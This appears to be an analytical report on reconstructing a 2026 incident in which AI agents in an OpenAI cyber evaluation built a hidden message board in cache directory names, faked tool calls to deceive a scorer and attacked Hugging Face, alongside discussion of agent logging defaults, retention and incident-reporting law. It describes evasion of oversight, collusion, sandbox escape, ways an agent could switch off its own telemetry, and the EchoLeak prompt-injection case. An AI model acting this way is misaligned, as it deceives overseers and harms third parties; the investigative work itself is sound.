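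To check whether agents had doctored their reasoning, Wijk and colleagues searched their full set of about 1,300 transcripts for plans to manipulate it, and found no evidence of any. This was one of twelve searches they ran on the set. For each search, GPT-5.6 Sol went through every part of the transcripts, listed the relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others. The search for manipulation did find many agents reminding themselves not to look at the answer to their task, so as not to become "poisoned". Those agents were careful about what their transcripts would contain, but they applied that care to what they read rather than to how they reasoned.

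The result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the investigators' searches missed things elsewhere. An early search for deception missed all the faked tool calls. A later search designed to find them still missed some, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. An agent good at disguising its reasoning would also not have needed to write down a plan to do so.

Wijk and colleagues saw only small, obvious tests of faking tool calls. They argue that if agents had progressed to fakery that left no trace, some intermediate attempts should have shown up. This argument is weaker for reasoning text, because faking a tool call took a lot of experimentation, some of which crashed the agents' own runs, while a model can change how it writes without breaking anything. The search therefore makes widespread, openly planned manipulation unlikely, but it provides little evidence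 about whether a few agents did it quietly.

The investigators also don't know why the agents seemed to assume that the scorer would ignore their reasoning. Besides OpenAI's training practice, they suggest that the idea may have come from the research paper about the test or from general knowledge of how scorers work. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" If that assumption explains why the agents wrote so openly, agents that expect a reader may not be as open. In one of OpenAI's later tests, telling Astra that a monitor was present changed how it wrote its reasoning.

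Still, the July reasoning often revealed what was hidden in the action record. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then pause. The recorded output is "SPOOFTEST", with no pause. In Wijk and colleagues' paraphrase, the agent then thought that the spoof had worked and the real output had not come back. Another agent wrote "real command not executed" after a similar trial. Someone with only the action record would have seen a command and a result, perhaps with an odd word in the output.

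### When reasoning corroborates an action log

Reasoning best supports an action log when the agent wrote it before acting, stated specifically what it would do, and a separate record shows that it did so. An agent called 49903 had prepared a script to send the other agents information about the scorer after 49903 submitted its work. It estimated the chance that a related trick would spoil its own result, decided the benefit was too small, and wrote "Don't". Minutes before submitting, it deleted the script. The deletion alone could have been tidying up, but together with the reasoning it is good evidence that 49903 deliberately changed its plan. It is weaker evidence that the estimated risk caused the change, since nobody knows what 49903 would have done if that risk had been lower.

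The same limit applies to the dispute over why the agents attacked Hugging Face. An analysis agent classified the motives of 100 agents and found that nearly all were interested in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 percent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent, though Wijk and colleagues thought the two were often hard to separate. The reasoning is therefore strong evidence that most of these agents had the scorer in mind, which Hugging Face could not have learned from its logs. It doesn't show that Hugging Face was wrong to think the agents wanted solutions, or which agents would have joined the attack for one motive alone.

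Agreement between the reasoning record and the action record is weak evidence when one depends on the other. An agent learns what its command did by reading the output. If something falsifies that output, the agent may believe it and repeat the error in its logged reasoning. An investigator would then find two matching entries that both came from the same false output.

Agents can also be sincere and mistaken. The July agents built large projects to deceive a scorer that they believed read their transcripts, but OpenAI was not using that kind of scorer. Their reasoning is good evidence of what they believed but no evidence of how the test worked. The agent that founded the message board also seems to have misread its own role. It thought other agents had discovered messaging independently, when its posts had helped inspire them.

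Reasoning text can also reveal a gap in the log. Two of the board messages that Wijk and colleagues traced, both from the same agent, had no matching action because a container reset had erased that part of the agent's record. The reset also returned the agent's memory to an earlier point. In its surviving reasoning, the agent noted seeing messages that it had written but did not remember sending.

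## What is recorded before anything goes wrong

Wijk and colleagues could trace the July attack in detail because OpenAI had saved its agents' transcripts, including the raw reasoning. A business that builds an agent with ordinary tools may save far less. Its engineers usually choose logging settings based on debugging needs and storage costs, or keep the defaults.

### What common tools log by default

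Many companies record their software's activity with OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for describing what a program did and sending the description to storage. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and end time. Linked spans form a trace, which can cover an agent's work from a user's request through every model call and tool call.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists what the span for a model call should contain. Only the type of operation and the provider's name are always required. Logging software should add the model's name and a conversation identifier if it has them. OpenTelemetry also recommends recording token counts and sampling settings, such as temperature, which control how randomly the model chooses each token. The model requested and the model that answered have separate fields, so a log can show which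 version answered a request for a general model name. The provider field is less reliable because several hosting platforms accept requests in OpenAI's format, and the logging software may be unable to identify whose model is behind them.

None of these fields shows what anybody asked the agent to do. By default, software that follows the convention leaves out the system instructions, the messages sent to the model and the model's replies. For tool calls, it records the tool's name and the call's identifier, but includes the arguments and results only if a developer opts in. If an agent deleted a database, the default log might show that it used a command-line tool for three seconds at 14:02, but not the command. OpenTelemetry explains that the omitted content is often large and sensitive. It can be expensive to store, and a company may have to restrict access to it more tightly than to ordinary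 operating data.

OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern store the content elsewhere and put a reference to it in the span. Engineers can then see the timings without seeing customers' messages. But the convention had only a "TODO" where it should have explained how to write those references, so two companies could both follow the advice and link their records in incompatible ways. The conventions now have their own repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice, and TrueFoundry, a software vendor, describes them as still in development.

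Agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents, have their own logging defaults. Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* explains that the company's Agent SDK, which runs the same harness as Claude Code, exports nothing until a developer turns telemetry on and chooses where to send it. Even then, it sends mainly durations, token counts and the names of models and tools. Separate switches add users' prompts, tool arguments such as shell commands, and the full input and output text of each tool. Another switch saves every request to Claude and every response, but the SDK removes Claude's extended thinking from these, so a developer who turns on every switch still exports no reasoning text.

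Claude Code also saves session files, like those McCanna opened, on the computer where it runs, so a company that never turned on telemetry may still have a transcript. The agent may be able to access that copy through its own commands.

OpenAI's Agents SDK has the opposite default. According to *Tracing*, a page of its documentation, the SDK records model calls, tool calls and handoffs between agents, including their inputs and outputs. Each recorded operation, called a span, has a start and end time, which the July transcripts lacked for individual actions. The SDK sends the traces to OpenAI unless the developer changes the destination, and the developer can also exclude sensitive content or turn tracing off. Two businesses that kept the default logging settings could therefore have very different evidence after an incident, depending on which company's SDK they had used.

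The add-on package *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation* records prompts and completions by default, although OpenTelemetry advises against it. Sentry, a service developers use to track errors, also records the inputs and outputs of models and tools by default in its integration for OpenAI's kit. An investigator who hears that a company "uses OpenTelemetry" still needs to see the company's configuration from the day of the incident, since prompts may be missing from a log only because nobody turned on the setting that records them.

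### Sub-agents, permissions and gaps

An agent can hand part of its work to other agents, called sub-agents. In Anthropic's traces, a sub-agent's model calls and tool calls appear beneath the tool call that started it, so readers can follow the delegation. It is harder to tell which person a request came from when one deployment serves many people, because the log records the credential the service uses with Anthropic and the developer has to attach each user's identity separately.

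Permissions are also hard to recover. Anthropic's telemetry includes decisions about whether a tool may run and changes to the permission mode. These entries cover the permissions that came up during a run, but an investigator may need to know everything the agent was allowed to do, including what it never tried. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for a new agent's name, version and description, but none for its permissions. Unless the company saved its old configuration, an investigator may have trouble showing that an agent exceeded its authority.

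The record will have gaps even if a developer turns on all the content switches. According to Anthropic's monitoring reference, Claude Code records a tool's output only when the call succeeds. The trace therefore contains no output event for a call that raises an error, though that error may have led the agent to try something worse. By default, Claude Code also cuts off recorded tool content at 60 kilobytes.

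Claude Code sends traces and log events in batches every five seconds. If somebody kills the process, any data not yet sent is lost, so an emergency shutdown can leave investigators without a record of the agent's last actions. A project's settings file can also switch off a type of telemetry, unless the company has fixed that setting at a higher priority level. An agent allowed to edit the project's files might be able to stop the logging of later sessions this way.

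### How long the records last

In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, but for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies, and otherwise as the law required. If an agent did harm that went undetected within those 30 days, its records would therefore be deleted on the default schedule.

OpenAI and Anthropic also offer approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which they don't store the data unless the law requires it. Turning off storage in a program doesn't have the same effect. *ZDR Reasoning Agent*, a documentation page from the agent framework company Agno, warns that this setting stops OpenAI from storing application state, but OpenAI may still keep data to monitor for abuse. If a customer says it had "turned storage off", an investigator should still ask OpenAI what it has.

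A zero-retention agreement with OpenAI also makes the Agents SDK's tracing unavailable. The customer then loses both the provider's copy of the conversation and the trace it would have had by default. It has only the records its own software saved, which may include the encrypted reasoning.

Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in these cases. They suggest that strict eligibility rules for zero retention could at least reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse. Such rules would help keep malicious customers from getting these contracts, but would do little about an agent that goes wrong while working for an honest customer.

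### What investigators want kept

Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep the inputs and outputs of every part of an agent, including the filters, the code that interprets the model's output and any second model that checks the first. They give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because its harness doesn't show it all the error messages. In a log of the model alone, the failure could look like bad reasoning. Each log entry should include the time, anonymized user and session identifiers, and the name of the component that produced it.

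Besides the activity log, an investigator needs the exact model and version, the runtime settings, and a history of changes to the model and the surrounding software. After a serious incident, the investigator may also need access to the model itself. These requirements go beyond the default trace, which can name a model without showing what changed since the previous version.

Records of tools should cover what each tool could do, what the agent tried to do with it and how the agent got access, since a credential from a user has different implications from an account the agent created for itself. Ezell and colleagues also ask for the tool's state before, during and after its use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Even a complete activity log won't contain some of this. For example, screenshots of today's session may not show that the user agreed to a website's data-collection policy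 last week.

Under their proposal, an incident report could contain redacted logs, the model version and a description of the tools, while the company keeps the rest of this information for investigators who ask. They recommend a default storage period similar to existing ones, with extensions when an investigation needs them. They also suggest longer storage for agents in riskier settings, such as those that help people make financial decisions or can access their accounts.

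Ezell and colleagues' main example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. They couldn't determine from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a legitimate request or had recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway. They wanted the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning. A log using OpenTelemetry's defaults would have contained none of these.

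### What full logs cost

Storing every request in full can take a lot of space, because each one repeats the conversation so far. If an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the finished conversation is 200,000 tokens long, but the saved requests total about 20 million tokens. A harness can avoid most of this by saving only what each step adds. It must then also record each point where compaction replaced the history, or nobody can work out what the model received.

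Privacy is harder to fix. An agent that sorts somebody's email reads messages from people who never chose to use it, and a full log copies those messages into another system. Tool results can also contain passwords and access keys. During the July attack, agents inside OpenAI read 956 stored secrets, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. If an agent prints a secret, the log copies it, and anyone who can read the log may be able to use the secret until somebody changes it.

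A harness can remove secrets before it writes a log entry, but this can destroy evidence. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion by matching credentials. If the only copies had been in a log that blanked out every credential, OpenAI would have had nothing to match. A harness could instead replace each secret with a short code calculated from it using a private key. Investigators with the key could then test for a match without the log exposing the secret.

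### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems. These include AI used in listed areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An ordinary coding agent usually falls outside both groups.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks or substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article doesn't mention prompts, reasoning text or tool calls. It gives a detailed list only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

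Unless another law provides otherwise, Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. The duties cover only logs under the company's control. A deployer therefore has no duty to keep reasoning text that its model provider withholds.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems on the EU market. Until they have informed the authorities, providers may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

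The EU has postponed most of this. The 2026 Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 73 has little practical effect until then because it depends on those rules to define which systems are high-risk.

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Next Web points out that this duty begins only when a model goes on the market, and the research model behind most of the July attack never did. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a product's release. Its logging rules would still apply to a laboratory that used its own system to screen job applicants, because they cover high-risk systems that a company puts into service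 for its own use.

California's SB 53 covers models that developers use only internally. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not the developer has released it. Large developers must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act also appears to cover internal models, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

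| Law | When the developer must report | In effect | Covers a model used only inside a laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Within 15 days of becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028 | Generally no |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 | No |
| California SB 53 | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 | Yes |
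| New York RAISE Act | Within 72 hours of learning of the incident | From January 2027 | Apparently yes |

However, SB 53 covers only four kinds of incident. The first two are theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, which count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

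The July agents might fit that last category, because some of them faked tool calls to fool a scoring program in a test that wasn't designed to provoke deception of OpenAI. But a lawyer could argue that a scoring program isn't a control, or that the faked calls didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. SB 53 sets deadlines for reporting an incident but doesn't specify which agent records a developer has to keep.

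Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish agent traces showing what engineers asked for and what the agents did. American states have so far relied on more general powers, including demands to preserve documents, which can protect only records that still exist when the demand arrives. The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena weeks later.

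### How long records go unread

These laws set deadlines that run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, except for Article 55, which has no fixed limit. A record can exist for months before the company becomes aware of the incident. One company learned in August 2026 that its agent had accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June, and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Other cases from 2026 also came to light slowly.

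| Incident | When it happened | When the company running the agents knew | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the government |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Incident in a Google test | May | By September | Confirmed by Google in September |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face |

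The attack on Hugging Face has the shortest delay in the table, and Hugging Face itself found it first. OpenAI's staff had seen earlier warnings about the agents but let the evaluation continue. If an agent reads a file without disrupting anything, the victim may not notice.

Given these delays, 30 days of storage looks too short. The access to the Medicare portal went undiscovered for at least 44 days. A customer whose only record was on a provider's server with 30-day storage would have lost it by then, unless the provider had already flagged the activity. Six months of storage would have been enough for every case in the table. The laboratories had their own internal records, which may not follow the schedule they set for customers, but a customer could take just as long to notice a problem.

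Reading the logs earlier would help more than storing them longer. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should examine how an agent reached its result as well as whether it passed. They ran 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, which tests agents as airline customer-service staff. They then used AI systems to look for suspicious results in the logs and checked the flagged tasks by hand. Half of the 50 tasks had errors or ambiguities. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model completed on all five attempts from 20.8 to 40 percent.

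The logs also showed risks that a company comparing models by score would have missed. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same, but simulated customers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the objection that reading logs at scale means trusting other AI systems, which make mistakes and cost money to run. They answer that recognizing a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting competently over thousands of steps. That seems right when evaluators know what they are looking for, but it is less reassuring about behaviour nobody expected, because an early search of the July transcripts for deception missed all the faked tool calls. For rare, serious events such as a deleted database, Kirgis and colleagues recommend a search that misses as few cases as possible, since people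 can check a small number of false alarms by hand.

Log searches depend on what somebody chose to record. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a practical guide, distinguishes studying existing logs from creating logs to answer a particular question. Evaluators can do either, and can rerun a test if they forgot to save the tool results. Someone investigating a past incident has to start with existing logs.

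Kirgis and colleagues think log analysis remains uncommon because it is expensive and evaluators face few consequences for skipping it. The reporting laws do little to change this for companies that run agents, because a company that reads its logs promptly may find an incident that it has to report within days and might otherwise never have learned about.

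## Rebuilding the record of the July 2026 attack

On 27 June 2026, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's security software raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which ones respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also linked it to agents using Artifactory, the server that supplied their software packages, as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

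OpenAI therefore had the relevant records, and had interpreted them largely correctly, before the attack began. A week later, heavy traffic from the agents knocked Artifactory offline. Responders investigating the outage found an unauthorized user account and plugins that could run commands, and concluded that someone had gained administrator access. But the incident response leaders did not yet know that the message board existed or that the agents' communication mattered, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Investigators later had to reconstruct much of what followed from incomplete data.

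### The message board that came before

OpenAI took the compromised server offline on 5 July and brought a rebuilt one online the next day. Wijk and colleagues relay OpenAI's assurance that the switch wiped the cache, where Artifactory keeps copies of files it has fetched, and erased every message on the board. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old server's storage. Both can be true, because the new server could have started empty while OpenAI kept a copy of the old one. Neither of the two main reports makes clear whether that copy includes the messages.

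If it does, the outside investigators never saw them. Wijk and colleagues read only one transcript from before the switch. It came from the agent believed to have been the first to gain administrator access, on 26 June. They saw no board activity between that date and 6 July. OpenAI attested that the investigators were missing no critical steps from this period.

The missing messages are relevant to where the agents got the idea for the July board. OpenAI reports that the research model had been in training while an earlier board was running. A later review of its training found that agents had occasionally learned to use improvised channels, and that training had reinforced the habit. The July transcripts alone could easily make a learned habit look like a new discovery, because they show the board's founder, PHASEONE10841, finding that it could create directories in the cache and realizing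 hours later that their names could carry messages.

### Who could have altered the July messages

The agents wrote the messages on the July board, and the only full copy was on a server they were attacking. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, and the entries run through 19 July.

Wijk and colleagues were mainly concerned about changes on 19 July, because by then agents had administrator permissions on the cluster of machines running Artifactory and could probably have edited or deleted messages. But the board had been exposed for about a week before anyone copied it. OpenAI's table of events shows that at 08:46 UTC on 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its login tokens and forged an administrator's token. Half an hour later they used the token to query eight functions reserved for administrators. The key still worked on 19 July, when agents running on a different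 model recovered it from the cache.

There is no evidence that an agent altered the record. Wijk and colleagues considered significant alteration unlikely but couldn't rule it out. In the transcripts, they saw agents try to edit or delete messages, but none succeeded, and the agents seemed to have little reason to do so. The transcripts support their judgement up to 13 July. For the following week, they had no transcripts from the agents involved and had to rely mostly on the apparent lack of motive.

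The transcripts also allow a partial check, because they contain messages that agents wrote and read. Wijk and colleagues used them to build a second collection of about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, compared with roughly 70,000 messages and files in OpenAI's copy of the board. They attribute some of the excess to double counting and probably more of it to failed posts, such as messages that were too long. That is plausible, but a deleted message would also appear in a transcript and be missing from the copy, so an investigator would need the server's response to each attempted post to tell failed messages from deleted ones.

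OpenAI's responders also changed the evidence. OpenAI reports that in the first hours of 20 July they disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. They also reinstalled the software on compromised machines. They had good reason to act quickly, but steps like these can destroy traces that nobody has copied yet.

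In one case, copying files before removing them helped connect OpenAI's investigation to Hugging Face's. Agents had been storing stolen data and attack tools in a user's account at an outside company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Responders kept copies of the public files there when they removed them, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face had also come across the account, so OpenAI might still have made the connection without the copies, but it would have depended more on what Hugging Face had found.

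According to OpenAI's table, containers and storage volumes that agents had created in the company's systems were deleted at 17:11 on 19 July. OpenAI doesn't identify who or what deleted them. The agents may have done it themselves, because OpenAI's responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 26 minutes later.

### Three visits, three sets of data

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt planned a single two-day visit to OpenAI but made three visits. What they could find out depended heavily on the data available each time.

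| Visit | Transcripts | Message board data | What became possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000 reconstructed entries, then a copy with 1.2 million | Reading selected runs and asking for more data |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | The same copy | Decoding files, estimating times, starting to trace messages to agents |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The same copy | Tracing nearly any message to its author and following projects over several days |

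The full copy of the board arrived late on the last day of the first visit. Wijk and colleagues wrote in the draft they submitted on 1 August that they could not draw confident conclusions, because they did not know how OpenAI had assembled the data or how much was missing. Two days later they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader datasets. They were willing to continue with the existing data as long as they could describe its limits, and OpenAI chose that option because collecting the rest would take much longer.

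During the second visit, the investigators took a random sample of 100 board messages, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could match only three of those 15 to an author in their transcripts. OpenAI later matched six, then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and matched 25 percent of them. Allowing for missed matches, OpenAI estimated that the 285 transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of agent activity. It invited the investigators back to look at a more complete set.

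OpenAI had compiled the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as references to Hugging Face's internal systems or the vulnerabilities the agents used. The search terms also included the message board's address, so it isn't clear why the search missed so many of the agents that used the board. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule, close to one the investigators had proposed. It supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address followed by "zz", the letters agents put at the start of their messages. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some already in the earlier set. Wijk and colleagues reached their estimate of a little over 90 percent by repeating the message test on the combined set.

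The simpler rule also made percentages more meaningful. In a set chosen for signs of intrusion, nearly every agent will seem to have joined the attack, because agents that stayed out are less likely to be included. With the larger set, Wijk and colleagues could calculate how many of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack went on to join it. More than 90 percent did, though some may have taken part only briefly.

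With more data, the investigators also corrected a misreading. They had thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a phase of one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name and usually referred to PHASEONE[big], which took over the founder's work and assigned tasks to others. (The brackets mark where OpenAI redacted part of the name.) The investigators had also been unsure whether each name on the board belonged to a single agent, and became more confident that it did once they could match messages to transcripts.

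After the second visit, the investigators still couldn't tell how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. They didn't recognize until the third visit that agents had faked some of their tool calls. If they had based their report on the planned two days, they would have missed the faked calls and might have mistaken a key coordinator for a stage in a plan.

Some results in the final report do not use the larger set, and Wijk and colleagues mark these in footnotes. For example, the finding that agents often acknowledged they were doing something unintended comes from searches of 10 to 30 transcripts. These searches show that some agents reasoned this way, but they are weak evidence of how many did.

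### From directory names to messages

OpenAI's copy of the cache contained about 20 million files and directories. Agents started their messages with "zz" so that they would appear first in the tool they used to read the cache, which listed names in reverse alphabetical order. Filtering for "zz" left about 1.2 million entries. Wijk and colleagues, working with an OpenAI researcher, checked a sample of the remaining entries and found no sign of deliberate communication, although most seemed related to cheating on cyber tasks.

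Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. A directory name can hold only a little text, so an agent that wanted to share a program encoded it as text, cut the text into hundreds or thousands of pieces and created a directory named with each piece. To recover the files, the investigators grouped names that followed the same pattern, sorted them by the numbers the agents had included, joined the pieces and tried to decode the result as a known type of file.

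Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489. The other 1,366 were incomplete or corrupted. The remaining entries were about 63,000 ordinary messages and some that they could not classify. Each directory name was recorded at the time, but the reassembled files are reconstructions. They are fairly trustworthy because most were compressed archives, which usually fail to open if pieces are missing or out of order. However, the team ran or inspected only a small fraction of the decoded files, so most of what the agents shared this way remains unread.

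### Estimating when each action happened

The board entries had times, but the transcripts gave only each run's approximate start and end. The order of actions within one transcript was usually clear, but the investigators needed a common clock to tell whether one agent acted before another. They found a way to estimate one on their second visit.

The investigators began with moments when an agent saw the real time, for example by running the `date` command or receiving a web page whose header gave the current time. Many of these clues existed only because the agents had reached the internet, which OpenAI had meant to prevent. A program extracted the times and discarded any that conflicted with the order of the transcript or with its start and end. Near the beginning of a run, the investigators sometimes used the time of the agent's first post on the board instead.

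These known times served as anchors. Between two anchors, the method spread the entries evenly. If entries *a* and *b* have known times *T(a)* and *T(b)*, the estimate for an entry *k* between them is:

*T(k) = T(a) + (k − a) / (b − a) × (T(b) − T(a))*

Suppose entry 100 happened at 10:00 and entry 120 at 10:10. The method allows 30 seconds per entry, so it puts entry 105 at 10:02:30. But if the command in entry 102 took eight minutes to run, entry 105 happened after 10:08. The method can't detect this delay because it assigns the same duration to every entry.

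For times before the first anchor or after the last, the investigators extrapolated from nearby anchors if at least four fitted a straight line well. Otherwise they used OpenAI's approximate start or end time. They also adjusted for container resets, but OpenAI redacted how, so outsiders can't fully reproduce the method.

Wijk and colleagues tested the method by hiding one known time, estimating it from the known times around it, and comparing the estimate with the actual time. They did this about 139,000 times. The median error was about 12 seconds, 90 percent of estimates were within about a minute, and 99.8 percent were within five minutes. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours.

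These results overstate the method's accuracy, as the investigators acknowledge. They tested it only on known times that had another known time before and after them, and known times tend to cluster. An agent that checks the clock five times in two minutes therefore provides several easy tests. Actions are hardest to date when they fall in a long gap, such as three hours in which the agent never sees the time, but such a gap provides no tests.

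At the investigators' request, OpenAI provided a better test by looking up the exact times of 20 actions in its own records. The ten that were anchors were accurate to within seconds, and the estimates for the ten between anchors were accurate to within a few minutes. Ten cases are too few to show how often large errors occur, but they suggest that an action between anchors may be dated less precisely than the 12-second figure implies.

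OpenAI could retrieve the times of those 20 actions but said that recovering the rest was not feasible with the time and computing power available. If the harness had written a time beside each tool call in the transcript, nobody would have needed to estimate it.

Errors of a few minutes don't matter for the overall story, which unfolded over days, but they can matter when an argument depends on what happened just before an event. On the evening of 9 July, an agent warned others to stop an experiment with oversized command outputs because the volunteers had gone silent. Wijk and colleagues found that seven runs had ended in the five minutes before the warning, while no other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four. This suggests that the experiment crashed them. But the end times were approximate and some transcripts were cut off early, so moving two or three runs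 by a few minutes would weaken the pattern. The investigators say they did not confirm the cause.

### Using the suspect's model as the analyst

A small team could not have read all 1,300 transcripts. Even if each had been only a million tokens long, or about 750,000 words, reading one at 250 words a minute would have taken 50 hours. Reading them all would have taken one person about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. Many transcripts were several times longer than a million tokens.

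Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed their own teams of agents. OpenAI provided the computing, worth an estimated $400,000, for free. It also raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. Sol's safeguards against cyber misuse initially interfered with the reading because the transcripts were full of hacking, so OpenAI supplied a version without those safeguards.

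The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. An open-ended search for interesting behaviour produced many claims that did not hold up, though it also led to some real examples of agents in conflict. A model that sorted messages by topic could not reliably distinguish attempts to fool the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so the investigators combined the two categories in their charts.

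Even correct output was hard to use. The agents reduced what would have been an impossible amount of reading, but they still wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and often failed to highlight the most important findings. In six days, Wijk and colleagues did not have time to read and incorporate much of the analysis from three of their twelve searches, which covered large joint projects, team structures and attempts to evade security checks.

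Sol also had something like a conflict of interest, because the investigators were asking it to report on the agents in the attack, some of which ran on Sol. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught one. They also worried that reading so many transcripts of agents colluding might make an analysis agent more likely to collude.

Using another company's model would have avoided some of this, but OpenAI would have had to give a competitor's model access to its raw reasoning text. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines might have avoided that, though the model would have been less capable. Having two different models analyze the same sample could at least have shown where the findings depended on Sol.

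The investigators think a human with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say an investigation like theirs would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time available. Both claims seem right. The results are more reliable where a person could check them against a quotation or a board message than where they depend on the AI having read everything correctly.

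### Comparing the chronologies

OpenAI and the outside investigators published on the same day. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand, though OpenAI had drawn on their findings. Readers can therefore compare the two accounts, at least roughly.

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First use of the main message board | 8 July, about 23:00 | 8 July, 16:01 |
| Agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, about 09:40 | 10 July, 09:41 |
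| Agent reads files from a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 04:40 | 11 July, 04:38 |
| Agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 16:00 | 11 July, 16:07 |

Three of the four times agree to within minutes. This supports the estimates, but the confirmation is not fully independent because the investigators relied on timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the attack.

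The two accounts date the first post on the message board about seven hours apart, probably because they differ on what counts as a message. OpenAI dates it to a successful request to create a directory. According to Wijk and colleagues, PHASEONE10841 spent about seven hours creating test directories before it used one to ask other agents for help. If OpenAI's entry refers to the first of those tests, both times are correct. The server's log could show that a directory had been created, but the agent's reasoning was needed to show when it started using directories to communicate.

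The reports also differ on how many credentials the agent found on 10 July. Wijk and colleagues describe two that worked, while OpenAI counts 14 valid ones in a public Hugging Face dataset. The agent may have tested two first and the rest later, but neither report explains the difference.

The two accounts also differ on the end of the attack. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that Sol had identified as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them but don't know what it was. OpenAI's table contains no matching event. Messages on the board fell sharply, and the investigators describe the attack as winding down.

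Yet OpenAI dates some of the most serious intrusions to the following 24 hours. Late on 12 July, agents connected a hijacked machine to Hugging Face's private network, and shortly before 01:00 on 13 July they downloaded the company's source code. The number of messages is a good measure of how many agents were taking part, but not of how much harm they were doing.

OpenAI did not control the logs behind Hugging Face's own timeline, which gave them an advantage over everything OpenAI provided. But it was hard to tell from them which agent was behind a request, because the agents shared stolen credentials and sent traffic through other people's systems. In one especially roundabout case that OpenAI describes, an agent packed a small web page into a very long address and had a public screenshot service open it. Code in the page used a stolen credential to request data from Hugging Face and displayed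 the answer, which the agent then read from the screenshot. Hugging Face's server would presumably have recorded a visit from the screenshot service, and an investigator would need the agent's transcript to connect that visit to the agent.

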